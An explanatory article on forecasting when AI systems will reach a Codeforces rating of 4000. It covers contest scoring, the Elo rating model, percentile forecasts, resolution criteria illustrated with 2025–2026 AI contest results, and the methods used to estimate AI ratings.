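# Forecasting when AI systems will reach given competitive-programming ratings

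## Contests, ratings and percentile forecasts

In competitive programming, people write programs to solve mathematical and logical puzzles against the clock. One of the main venues is Codeforces, a website that Mike Mirzayanov and other programmers from Saratov State University in Russia opened in 2009. It holds a contest, called a round, about once a week. After each round, the site updates every participant's rating, a number that estimates their skill from past results. A rating near 1600 is higher than those of roughly nine in ten contestants, and the strongest active humans had ratings between about 3400 and 3800 in spring 2026.

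Since 2022 researchers have rated AI systems on the same scale as human contestants, so we can ask when an AI will reach a given rating, such as 4000. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 language models on recent Codeforces problems, and all but two ranked in the lowest quarter of human participants. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at one of the world's hardest contests, scoring 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Forecasting such fast progress requires knowing what a rating measures and how to express uncertainty about a date.

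### A Codeforces round

All the problem statements appear when the round starts. A contestant picks one, writes a program and submits it to the site, which runs it on a series of tests. Each test is an input for which the program must print a correct answer within fixed time and memory limits. The default rules, which Mirzayanov posted, give contestants two hours and five problems, though organisers often change both numbers. Harder problems are worth more points. Intellegent (2026), one of the organisers of Round 1100, announced nine problems in three hours, with 500 points for the first and 5,000 for the last.

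During the round, the site checks each submission against only a small set of tests, called pretests, and immediately tells the contestant whether the program passed. The site runs the full set after the round ends, and a program that fails any of those tests scores nothing, even if it passed the pretests. Under the default rules, contestants who give up the right to resubmit a problem may also read other people's solutions to it and try to "hack" one by proposing an input that they expect to make it fail. A contestant gains 100 points for a successful hack and loses 50 points for a failed one.

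A problem also loses 1/250 of its starting value every minute, and each earlier submission on the same problem takes off another 50 points, but a solved problem never scores below 30% of its starting value. A 1,500-point problem therefore loses 6 points a minute. A contestant who solves it after 40 minutes, on the second try, gets 1,500 − 240 − 50 = 1,210 points. One who solves it on the first try in the last minute of a two-hour round gets 780, according to a worked table on Codeforces.

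In the site's Educational Rounds, a wrong submission adds a ten-minute penalty instead of deducting points. In *Educational Codeforces Round 187* (MikeMirzayanov, 2026), contestants also had twelve hours after the contest ended to hack any solution.

Codeforces sorts its rounds into divisions so that contestants get problems suited to their level. Division 1 is for contestants rated 1900 and above, Division 2 for those up to about 2100, Division 3 for those up to 1600 and Division 4 for those up to 1400. Some combined rounds are open to everybody. Quan and colleagues found that problems in the mid-2024 contests had an average difficulty of 2533 in Division 1 and 1276 in Division 4, on the site's own scale. Two divisions often compete at the same time on different problem sets. For example, misteg168 (2026), in *Codeforces Round 1093 (Div. 1, Div. 2)*, announced an April 2026 round with five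 problems for Division 1, six for Division 2 and two hours for each division.

### The Elo model and how ratings move

A score of 4,000 points in one round is hard to compare with the same score in another, because the problems and opponents are different. In *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, Ebtekar and Liu (2021) write that contests need ratings because raw scores are comparable only within one event, and comparing people across events requires the whole history of who finished above whom.

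Codeforces draws on that history with a version of the Elo model, which began in chess. If one contestant's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the model puts the probability that the first finishes ahead of the second at

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the probability is one half. For a lead of 200 points, 10 to the power −0.5 is 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76. For a lead of 400 points, 10 to the power −1 is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91. The chess site Lichess gives the same figures as odds, about 3 to 1 for 200 points and 10 to 1 for 400. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference in ratings, so it is the same for a contestant rated 4000 against one rated 3600 as for one rated 1600 against one rated 1200.

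A Codeforces round has thousands of contestants instead of chess's two, so the site applies the formula to every pair. A contestant's expected place is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each of the others will finish ahead. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) gives two examples from a Division 1 round that year. Gennady Korotkevich ("tourist"), rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and "Petr", rated 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7.

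After the round, the site compares each contestant's expected place with their actual one. Contestants who place better than expected gain rating, and those who place worse lose it. Suppose a contestant rated 1900 is expected to finish 400th and finishes 100th. Under the 2015 formulas, the site takes the geometric mean of the two places, which is 200, and finds the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish 200th in that field. If that rating is 2060, the contestant moves halfway there and gains 80 points. Finally, the site makes a small correction to all the ratings to stop their total from creeping upwards.

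This calculation uses points only to rank contestants, so one who wins with double the runner-up's score gains exactly as much as one who wins narrowly. Ratings are also purely relative, so if every contestant improved by the same amount, no rating would change as a result.

In May 2026 the top ten ratings on Codeforces ranged from 3376 to 3792, with the contestant "Benq" rated highest. Under the formula, a contestant rated 4000 who met those ten in a single round would have a 0.77 probability of finishing ahead of Benq and an expected place of about 1.8. To hold a rating of 4000, a contestant has to win a large share of rounds against the best human contestants, because finishing third or fourth lowers the rating.

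New accounts need separate treatment because they have no past results. A newcomer's profile shows a rating of 0, but the calculations start from 1400. MikeMirzayanov explained when he introduced the rule that the site adds 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating over the first six rounds, on top of the usual gains and losses. The displayed rating is therefore 900 points below the one used in the calculations after the first round, and the two match after the sixth.

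Codeforces ratings are still imprecise. Ebtekar and Liu describe parts of the Codeforces system as ad hoc heuristics meant to separate the top players and limit rating inflation, and their own system predicted contest results more accurately. But the Elo formula makes the ratings testable, since a player rated 400 points above another should finish ahead about ten times in eleven.

### Problem difficulty and titles

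Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants. A problem's difficulty is the rating at which a contestant has an even chance of solving it during a round. The Elo formula gives the chance for contestants with other ratings, with *d* now the contestant's rating minus the problem's difficulty. In the Codeforces post that introduced these difficulty ratings, Mirzayanov put the chance of solving a problem 200 points below one's own rating at 0.75, and 400 points below at 0.9. By the same formula, a contestant rated 3000 has about a 5% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 3500.

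These figures reflect how people performed under contest conditions, which is not quite the same as how hard the underlying idea is. One contestant replying to the post thought a problem with a difficulty of 2500 belonged nearer 1500, and was rated so high because everyone had been too lazy to read its long statement. Another suspected that the fourth and fifth problems of a round look harder than they are because people run out of time before reaching them. An AI system can read a page almost instantly, so it may find some problems much easier than their ratings suggest.

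Contestants talk about ratings mostly through titles, several of them borrowed from chess.

| Title | Rating from |
|---|---|
| Newbie | below 1200 |
| Pupil | 1200 |
| Specialist | 1400 |
| Expert | 1600 |
| Candidate Master | 1900 |
| Master | 2100 |
| International Master | 2300 |
| Grandmaster | 2400 |
| International Grandmaster | 2600 |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 |

Codeforces raised its title thresholds in 2015 because ratings had drifted upwards, owing to an influx of new users and flaws in the formulas. According to its announcement, a "red" (grandmaster) rating had become much easier to get than two years before. The same reform created the title of Legendary Grandmaster, which then began at 2900 and had four active holders.

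The table stops at 3000, but ratings can go higher. In August 2024 Korotkevich became the first human to reach 4000. Codeforces had no title for that rating, so it improvised one, "Tourist", and asked its users to vote on a more neutral name. By May 2026 his rating had fallen to 3428.

### Why forecasters chose this scale

Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, calls competitive programming a key test of reasoning in language models. Part of its appeal is that programs are graded automatically, and the tests are good because their writers try to catch plausible mistakes. Substitute tests made by outsiders are worse. Quan and colleagues report that programs that passed every test in CodeContests, an earlier public collection of problems, could still be wrong (about 4%) or too slow (about 42%). About 30% of contest problems also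 accept more than one correct output, and the contest site grades these with special checking programs that outsiders usually cannot get.

The supply of new problems matters as much. A language model may have seen an old problem and its solution in its training data, in which case a correct answer shows only that it remembered the solution. Testers can avoid this by using problems published after the model's training ended. Codeforces publishes new ones every week. Quan and colleagues counted 387 in 54 contests over six months of 2024, even with Division 1 excluded.

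A model's 40% pass rate on a set of problems means little unless one knows how hard the problems were. A rating accounts for difficulty and shows where the model would place among human contestants, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) uses ratings rather than pass rates for both reasons. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise compares the company's models with active participants on the Codeforces leaderboard. There are several ways to rate an AI system, and they can give different results, but all are meant to place it on the same scale as human contestants.

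An exam scored out of 100% stops being useful once the best models score 98%. Ratings have no maximum, so a forecaster can ask about 3000, 3500 and 4000, and later 4500, without changing the test. But in practice, ratings can't measure how much stronger a system is than the field once it wins every contest, because they are based on finishing above some rivals and below others.

The forum post *Naive projection about o4 and beyond*, which projected the Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models into 2026, has a more modest aim. It offers the projection as a "salient yardstick" for judging whether later progress is slowing down, keeping pace or speeding up. The post adds that ratings have risen in a fairly straight line elsewhere, for example in computer chess. That is weak evidence that Codeforces ratings will do the same, but the projection can still be a useful baseline for later results even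 if it turns out to be wrong.

### Forecasts as a spread of dates

A percentile forecast gives several dates for an event, each with the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by then. The usual probabilities are 10%, 50% and 90%, written 10/50/90. For example, a forecaster asked on 1 January 2030 when an AI will first reach some rating might answer July 2030, January 2032 and January 2040. She is giving a 10% chance that it happens in the first six months, 40% that it happens in the next year and a half, 40% that it happens in the eight years after that, and 10% that it happens later or never.

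The middle date is the median, which divides the probability in half. It is not the average date, which doesn't exist if there is any chance that the event never happens. The spread is lopsided, as such spreads often are, because the event cannot happen before today but could happen decades later than expected.

Now suppose a second forecaster answers October 2031, January 2032 and April 2032. If asked for a single date, both forecasters would say January 2032, which would hide how much their forecasts differ. Someone who needs six months to prepare for the event should start today if they rely on the first forecast, but can safely wait if they rely on the second.

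The two forecasters also disagree about what to expect if January 2032 passes without the event. A forecast consisting only of that date would give no further guidance. The first forecaster still has half of her probability left, and four fifths of it lies before 2040, so she now gives the event an 80% chance of happening by then. The second gives it an 80% chance of happening by April 2032. If April also passes, he has strong reason to suspect that his whole approach to the question was wrong, while she has learned rather little.

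Real forecasts can also share a median but have different ranges. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when an AI would become a superhuman coder. Two of its forecasters used the same kind of model and both got a median of 2027, but one's 10%-to-90% range was 2025 to 2039 and the other's was 2025 to 2033. A month later, the forecaster with the wider range updated the model, and his median moved to 2029. A reader who had seen only the 2027 median might take this for a correction, but 2029 was well within the range he had already given.

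## Deciding what counts as reaching the rating

In September 2025, after AI systems had done well at a major student contest, a commenter under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings offered to bet $100 that within a year an AI would beat "tourist" in three out of ten Division 1 rounds. Codeforces does not allow AI systems to compete in its rounds, so even if an AI became that strong, there might never be ten rounds to judge the bet by. The two sides could then argue about whether a test on old problems was good enough, or whether hundreds of copies of a model working together count as "an AI".

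Forecasters try to prevent such arguments by writing resolution criteria, the conditions for deciding whether and when a forecast event has happened. For a rating of 4000, the wording determines whether the event happened some time ago or may never happen. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems beat the best human contestants at several live contests, but no developer is known to have published a Codeforces rating of 4000 or higher for any of these systems.

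### An official rating or a simulated one

The simplest criterion is that an AI's Codeforces account displays a rating of 4000 or more. Anyone could check this, and the rating would come from live contests, where the AI works on unpublished problems at the same time as the humans and so cannot have seen the solutions.

An AI has no official way to earn a Codeforces rating. Since 14 September 2024, Codeforces' *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) has applied to everyone who takes part in a rated round, even out of competition. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem statement or complete a line of code, but they may not give it the problem and ask for a solution. MikeMirzayanov also insists on one account per person. Companies can have accounts for writing posts, but these do not take part in rated rounds.

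In *GrandCode*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe entering their AI system in three Codeforces rounds between 21 and 29 March 2026, using ordinary accounts despite the restriction, and coming first in each. Two were Division 2 rounds, and the third, Round 1088, was a combined round for both divisions. They report that GrandCode was also the first to finish all the problems in each round. It took 51 and 57 minutes in the Division 2 rounds and 101 minutes in the two-and-a-half-hour combined round.

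If such an account had gone on to reach 4000, the site could have deleted its rating afterwards. MikeMirzayanov has previously cancelled an account's results, banned it and removed it from the rating list because its owner had broken the one-account rule. A question that depends on the rating the site displays therefore needs a clause for ratings that the site later deletes. Excluding results from contests whose rules barred the AI is simpler, and it also avoids giving anyone with money on the question a reason to break those rules.

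The alternative is a simulated contest, in which a model solves the problems of a past round and the testers insert it into the human standings. Codeforces allows this, since its rule lets people use AI for practice outside contests. Simulation also makes it much easier to settle whether a model has reached the rating, because a developer can simulate as many rounds as it likes without asking permission.

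Simulated results are easier to inflate than live ones. The problems may have been in the model's training data, and the testers can choose rounds that suit the model or repeat a bad run. Li and colleagues note that the best earlier result, an eighth place for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, came from old problems, not a live contest. A question writer can prevent most of this by accepting only rounds held after the model's training cutoff and requiring testers to include every suitable round in the period they choose.

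### One model or a large system

GrandCode combines three language models with a component that writes test inputs designed to break the candidate programs. One model writes the solutions, a second proposes conjectures about the problem and checks them on small cases, and a third condenses long stretches of reasoning. On hard problems, the system continues training during the contest, using the results of its own tests, so the solving model changes slightly over the round.

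Other winning systems seem to have been simpler. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental model to generate solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit, according to the OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025). At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, OpenAI used one model with a small "harness", the software that surrounds a model. The Decoder reports that the harness was meant to increase test-time compute, the computation a model uses when answering a problem.

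Test-time compute can make a large difference to a system's results. The chip company Nvidia ran a system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, during the olympiad. For each problem, its model wrote 200 candidate programs. The system chose ten to submit, and the model used their scores to write the next 200. After four such rounds, the model wrote a final 1,000 and the system submitted ten of those. In total, the model wrote 1,800 candidates per problem for the 50 submissions that the olympiad allows.

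Ginsburg also gives results for a more general version of the system on the 2025 olympiad. With a single attempt at each problem, the model scored 304 points out of 600, below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. With 1,000 candidate solutions and 50 submissions per problem, it scored 502. Whether AI had reached the gold threshold would therefore have depended on whether the question was about "a model" or "a system".

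For most purposes, it is better to rate the whole system than a single model. People usually ask about a rating because they want to know what AI can do, and a one-model limit would be hard to check because developers don't always disclose how many models they use. But the system should stay the same throughout the test, and nobody should help it once a round has started.

### Tools, time and cost

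Human contestants can compile and run their programs before submitting them, so it seems fair to let an AI do the same. OpenAI's system at the ICPC had an environment for running code but no internet access, and Nvidia worked under the same conditions at the IOI. GrandCode can send formulas to an outside engine such as Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, so a strict ban on internet access might exclude it. But there is good reason for a ban, because an AI with a search tool might find published answers. A commenter on MikeMirzayanov's rule complained of groups on the messaging service Telegram that publish them.

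The length of the contest also affects the result. The algorithm contest at the AtCoder finals lasted seven hours. After two hours, the length of a typical Codeforces round, OpenAI's system had solved three of the five problems but not D or E, despite several attempts. It solved D after about three hours and E later. It would probably have won a two-hour contest too, since no human had solved more than one problem by then. But simulated contests should still use the round's own time limit, because a system that runs overnight may solve problems it could not have solved in two hours.

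The resources a system uses are harder to account for. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat 804 human contestants in a four-hour AtCoder contest. Sakana spent about $1,300, mostly on access to models from OpenAI and Google. It was a heuristic contest, in which contestants look for the best approximate solution to one open-ended problem. Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors during two five-hour sessions at the IOI, or at most 7,600 processor-hours. Ginsburg warns against reading this result as a comparison with humans on equal resources.

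Someone who wants to know when ordinary users will have such an AI should set a cost limit, perhaps $100 per round. But developers often don't disclose their costs. One commenter under jonathanirvings's post was still wondering what the ICPC runs had cost. A limit could therefore make the question impossible to settle, so it is safer to put the limit in a separate question.

### One good contest or a sustained rating

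A performance rating is the rating at which a contestant's expected place in one contest equals the place achieved. No finite rating meets this definition for a contest's winner. Under the Elo model, even the strongest contestant has a small chance of losing to each of the others, so the expected place is always slightly worse than first. A single round could settle whether an AI has reached a performance rating of 4000, but any victory could count as a performance above that level.

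GrandCode's two Division 2 wins do little to show whether its rating is closer to 3000 or 4000. A contestant rated 3000 who enters Division 2 out of competition would finish behind a rival rated 2100, the top of the division's usual range, only about 0.6% of the time. Against twenty such rivals, the contestant's expected place is 1.1. A contestant rated 4000 would have an expected place of almost exactly 1, so both would win nearly every time.

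The combined round is better evidence because Li and colleagues report that GrandCode beat several legendary grandmasters in it. But it is only one round, and even a contestant rated 4000 would lose nearly one round in four to the highest-rated human.

An AI system's score can also vary between runs on the same problems. Nvidia's system scored 535.4 points out of 600 at the IOI, against 498.27 for the best human and a gold-medal threshold of 361.12. After the olympiad, Nvidia ran its general system five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below the best human.

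An official rating smooths out some of this luck, but it can rise substantially even when an AI wins as expected. Suppose an AI is so far above the field that its expected place is 1.02, and it wins. Under the 2015 formulas, the target is the rating with an expected place of about 1.01, midway between its expected and actual places. Halving the distance to first place takes about 120 extra points, since 400 × log₁₀ 2 is about 120, and the AI gains about half of them, or 60 points.

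The same thing happens after each later win. An AI that won every round would go from 3800 to 4000 in about four rounds and then keep rising, whatever its real strength. Its rating would then depend mainly on how many rounds it had entered.

The word "reach" also needs a definition, since a rating can fall again, as Korotkevich's did after he reached 4000. If touching 4000 once is enough, an AI can qualify through a short run of luck. If the AI must hold the rating for a year, the answer comes at least a year late, and its developer has probably replaced it by then. A good compromise is to calculate one rating from ten or more Division 1 or combined rounds, which is also enough for a new account's displayed rating to catch up.

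### Who has to report the result

The conditions at the ICPC finals in September 2025 show how little an official endorsement may cover. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Its first answer was correct on 11 of them, and it solved the hardest on the ninth submission. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports the company's statement that the system competed under the same conditions as the students. It received the same PDF, had the same five hours, and submitted its programs to an official judge.

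OpenAI and the human teams had the same problems and time limit but used different machines. Each human team had three students sharing one computer. Commenters under jonathanirvings's post quoted the announcement as saying that OpenAI used a special test environment for AI and was not bound by the more restrictive one at the championship.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely in the ICPC World Finals, started ten minutes after the humans and solved 10 of the 12 problems, which would have put it in second place. Lin and Cheng (2025) write in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the ICPC confirmed the solutions but did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model. Google is therefore the only source for how Gemini produced the solutions.

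Nvidia's run at the IOI had even less oversight. The organisers did not supervise it or include it in the rankings, and Ginsburg calls it an unofficial benchmark. The AtCoder match was much more public. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system competed against 12 of the world's best programmers in Tokyo and solved two problems that none of them could. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for this contest and one for the heuristic contest just before it. OpenAI sponsored the event, but a result would have been hard to fake in front of so many experts.

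Contest organisers confirm few results, so a question writer could rarely rely on them alone. Independent testers have less reason to exaggerate than developers do, but they can only test models they have access to, and the strongest ones are often unreleased. The remaining source is the developers, whose reports are acceptable if they name the rounds and give enough detail for others to check. If a report includes the model's programs, anyone can easily check them by submitting them to Codeforces after the round.

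The criteria should also specify whether the date of the contest or the date of publication counts. The ICPC finals took place on 4 September 2025, but OpenAI and Google announced their results on 17 September. GrandCode won its last round on 29 March 2026, and the paper about it is dated 3 April, so a question with a deadline of 31 March could have had either answer. The date of publication is usually easier to establish.

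### 4000 or better than the best human

An AI could pass every active human noticeably before it reaches a rating of 4000. When Korotkevich reached 4000, an AI would have needed the same rating to match the best human. By spring 2026 the highest human rating was 3792, so an AI could have passed every active human and still been more than 200 points short of 4000.

If the question is meant to find out when AI overtakes people, a comparison with the best active human is more natural. But that target moves, and it drops if the leader has a few bad rounds or stops competing and no longer counts as active. Cheating could also distort it. MikeMirzayanov admits that the site cannot strictly enforce all of its rules in online contests, and if someone secretly used an AI to reach the top of the rating list, the target would be a machine's rating.

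A fixed number avoids these problems, although general inflation or deflation of ratings can still change what the number means. It also lets forecasters compare their answers with past ratings. Those interested in when AI will overtake humans can ask about a contest between an AI and the best human contestants instead of using a rating. OpenAI's victory at the AtCoder finals would have settled that question.

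### Three wordings applied to real events

Here are three ways to define "an AI reaches 4000".

- Strict: Codeforces displays a rating of at least 4000 for an account that it recognises as belonging to an AI.
- Moderate: someone publishes a rating of at least 4000 for an AI, based on ten or more live or simulated Codeforces rounds, with enough detail to check it.
- Loose: according to credible reports, an AI performs at the level of a contestant rated 4000.

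| Event | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC finals, September 2025: OpenAI solves 12 of 12 problems, best human team 11 | No | No, different contest | Arguable, the opponents were students |
| Three Codeforces rounds, March 2026: GrandCode comes first in all of them | No, ordinary accounts | No, too few rounds and two were Division 2 | Probably, because of the combined round |
| AtCoder finals, July 2026: OpenAI scores 8,300, best human 4,300 | No | No, different site | Yes |
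| IOI, August 2026: Nvidia scores 535.4, best human 498.27 | No | No, different contest | Arguable, the opponents were school pupils |
| Hypothetical: a developer publishes a rating of 4050 from ten simulated rounds | No | Yes | Yes |

A lenient judge might have settled the loose question in September 2025, and a stricter one in March or July 2026. In the ten months between the first and last of those dates, bettors could have disagreed about what Codeforces rating a team of students corresponds to. The other two wordings leave much less room for disagreement, but none of the four real events satisfies them.

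This list has no result from the 2026 ICPC finals because they have not taken place. In January 2026 the Dubai Media Office gave their dates as 15 to 20 November. The ICPC's own page now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027, still as the 2026 World Finals. OpenAI and Google are among the sponsors, so another AI entry is quite possible. If someone had asked in January whether an AI would win those finals by the end of 2026, the answer would be no, because the finals were moved to 2027.

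### Why a strict question may never resolve

An AI could be much stronger than a contestant rated 4000 and still have no official rating. For the strict question to resolve, the ability has to exist, Codeforces has to admit an AI to its rated rounds, and a developer has to enter enough of them. The probability that the question resolves by a given date is therefore

$$P(\text{resolves}) = P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{official rating} \mid \text{ability})$$

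where the last term is the probability of an official rating by that date, given that the ability exists. A forecaster might be 95% sure that an AI will have the ability by the end of 2027, but see only a 10% chance of an official rating by then. Her probability for the strict question is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. Someone who saw only that number might think that she expected little progress, when nearly all of her doubt is about the rules of a website.

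Requiring an official rating can also leave a percentile forecast without a median. A forecaster who thinks there is only a 40% chance that Codeforces will ever give an AI an official rating has to answer "never" for the 50% and 90% dates, even if she is certain about the technology.

Contest sites have little reason to open their ordinary rounds to AI, because people enter them to compete with each other. AtCoder also prohibits generative AI in principle during its regular algorithm contests (*Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, 2026), so an official rating is no easier to get there. Sites are more likely to make separate arrangements for AI. AtCoder has considered splitting its long heuristic contests into a humans-only division and one for people using AI, according to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC*. MikeMirzayanov has said that Codeforces will adapt its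 rules as the technology develops. But an AI that competed only in a separate division would not be rated on the same scale as humans.

Developers may also lose interest in competitive programming. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) reports that after the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's researchers called the result a capstone and named the discovery of new knowledge as the next frontier. The company still competed at AtCoder ten months later. But once a company has beaten the world's best programmers by a wide margin, it gains little publicity from announcing that its next model is rated 4100 instead of 3900.

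The moderate wording is less vulnerable to both problems. Meeting it does not require permission from Codeforces, and if developers stop publishing ratings, independent testers can simulate the rounds with any publicly available model. Their results may come a few months late, and their harness may be worse than the developer's, so AI systems could still reach the rating some time before a published result shows it. A forecaster should allow for that delay when choosing dates.

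### A model question

The following question uses the moderate wording. It has no cost limit and accepts simulated contests so that an AI can qualify without breaking any site's rules.

> When will someone first publish a Codeforces rating of 4000 or higher for an AI system? The question resolves on the date of publication, whether the publisher is the system's developer, Codeforces or an independent tester. The rating must come from at least ten Codeforces rounds, live or simulated, all of them Division 1 rounds or combined rounds open to Division 1 contestants. The publisher must name the rounds and include every such round between the first and the last. Every round must have taken place after the training data of all the models in the system ended, though the system may continue to learn while it works on a round. The system may contain any number of models and use any amount of computing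 power, but its design must stay the same for all the rounds, and nobody may help it after a round starts. It must have the same time limit as the human contestants and receive the usual penalties for wrong submissions. It may run programs on its own machines, but it may use the internet only to receive problems and submit solutions. A solution counts as correct only if it passes the full set of tests on Codeforces. The publisher must give the system's place in each round and explain how these results lead to a rating on the same scale as the human contestants. If the system came first in every round, the rating counts as higher than 4000. Results from other contest sites and from live rounds whose rules barred the system do not count. An official Codeforces rating counts if the site knowingly admitted the AI and the rating meets the conditions above. If the publisher withdraws the rating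 within 90 days because of an error, the question stays open. If Codeforces changes its rating scale, the threshold becomes the number on the new scale that corresponds to 4000 on the scale of December 2026. Forecasters give the dates by which they think the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and may answer "never" for any of the three.

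## Measuring a model's rating and its error

The model question requires publishers to explain how they turn an AI's results into a rating, because different methods can give very different ratings. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for its model R1 and later gave 1530 for the same version. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports 1442. A rating of 2029 would make R1 a Candidate Master, while either of the lower ratings would make it a Specialist, two titles below.

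Testers have two main ways to rate a model without entering it in live contests. They can insert it into the standings of past rounds and calculate which rating fits its place, or they can estimate its rating solely from which problems it solved.

### Fitting a rating to the model's place

Quan and colleagues used the standings for CodeElo. For each problem in a past round, the model writes a C++ program, and a bot submits it to Codeforces, which runs the full set of tests. The model gets up to eight attempts. Failed attempts before a correct one cost penalty points, as they would for a human, but there is no deduction for time because the testers assume that a model submits within the first minute. The final score gives the model a place *m* among the *n* human contestants. Its rating for the round is the number *r* that solves

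$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of human *i*. Each term is the Elo probability that this human finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the expected number of humans ahead. Raising *r* makes every term smaller, so a computer can find the solution by trying a value and moving up or down. The model's overall rating is the average over all the rounds.

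Strictly, the left side should be *m* − 1, because a contestant in third place has two rivals ahead. Suppose a model comes third in a contest against humans rated 1600, 1800, 2000, 2200 and 2400. If its rating were 2000, an average of 2.5 humans would finish ahead of it, so its rating must be higher. At 2112, the average is 2.00, which matches third place. CodeElo's formula sets the average to three instead, which gives a rating of 1888.

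In a real round, this hardly matters for a model in 500th place, but CodeElo's version gives a model in second place a rating at least 120 points lower. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses *m* − 1 in an otherwise identical formula to rate a system of four cooperating AI agents, so the two papers could give the same second-place finisher ratings that far apart.

OpenAI used a variant for its o3 model, described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It simulated 12 Division 1 and combined rounds held between December 2023 and August 2024, then looked for the single rating that made the results most likely. If $P_i(r)$ is the probability that a model rated *r* beats human *i*, the log-likelihood for one round is

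$$\ln L(r) = \sum_{i\ \text{behind}} \ln P_i(r) + \sum_{i\ \text{ahead}} \ln\bigl(1 - P_i(r)\bigr)$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is largest when the expected number of humans behind the model equals the actual number. For a single round, the rating is therefore the same as with the *m* − 1 formula. For several rounds, Quan and colleagues compute a rating for each round and average them, while OpenAI fits one rating to all the rounds and weights each round equally, however many people took part. OpenAI's fitted rating is finite even if the model wins a round, provided that somebody beat it in another.

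OpenAI tried the method on human contestants and recovered their known ratings. This supports the formula but does not test whether a model would score the same in a simulated round as in a real one.

The likelihood also treats the comparison with each human as separate evidence, but a model that gets stuck on one problem can fall behind hundreds of people at once. A margin of error derived from this likelihood would be far too small, so it is better to estimate the error from the variation between rounds.

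### Fitting a rating to the problems solved

*LiveCodeBench Pro* uses only the difficulty of each problem and whether the model solved it. Let $\pi_i(r)$ be the Elo probability that a model rated *r* solves problem *i*, given the problem's difficulty. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one, the model's rating is the *r* that maximises

$$\sum_{i} \bigl[\, y_i \ln \pi_i(r) + (1 - y_i) \ln(1 - \pi_i(r)) \,\bigr] - \frac{(r - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

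The sum measures how well a rating fits the results. The last term is a prior, an assumption made before the test that the rating is probably within about σ of μ. The prior has little effect on the estimate if the model tries many problems of suitable difficulty.

Without the prior, the best rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. Suppose a model tries ten problems of difficulty 2000, ten of 2400 and ten of 2800, and solves nine, five and one of them, for a total of 15. A contestant rated 2400 would solve 9.1, 5 and 0.9 on average, which also adds up to 15, so the model's rating is 2400.

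The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{400/\ln 10}{\sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i (1 - \pi_i)}}$$

again leaving out the prior. In this example it is 85 points. Problems near the model's own level reduce the error most, because π(1 − π) is largest when the chance of success is one half.

Another model might solve none of the problems at 2000, five at 2400 and all ten at 2800. It would also get 2400, because when two models try the same problems, this formula uses only the number solved. Solving fewer but harder problems earns a higher rating at the same pass rate, as the *LiveCodeBench Pro* paper says, but only if the models tried different problems. The correction for difficulty is useful in that case. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems on one technique and 37% on another, but its rating was 1923 on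 the first and 2495 on the second because the second group was much harder.

The formula also assumes that anyone who can solve hard problems will nearly always solve easy ones. AI systems are less consistent. In a March 2024 round, o3 solved problems rated 2400 and 2800 but failed one rated 2000, which a human with o3's rating of 2724 would solve about 98% of the time. Only one of the 1,162 programs it wrote for that problem was correct. A model's rating therefore depends more than a human's on which kinds of problem are in the test.

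### Speed, attempts and tools

Since points fall with time, a fast contestant can place highly without solving the hardest problems. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3 with few details of the test, *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024) calculated how much a model would need to solve to perform at that level, assuming it solved problems in order of difficulty, on the first attempt and within the first minute.

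In one Division 1 round, such a model would need to solve every problem rated up to 1600 and have an 83% chance of solving the next, rated 2100. In two other rounds, it would need to solve every problem rated up to 1700 and have a 69% to 75% chance of solving one harder problem, rated 2400 in one round and 2200 in the other. With one failed submission per problem, the required chances would be 10 to 13 percentage points higher, but the model would not need to solve harder problems.

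The worry was reasonable, but OpenAI's later paper shows that the company had removed much of the advantage. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved it with the same number of failed attempts. Using o3's real speed on a large computer cluster would have produced a higher rating. In the paper, o3 also solved some very hard problems, including one of difficulty 3400.

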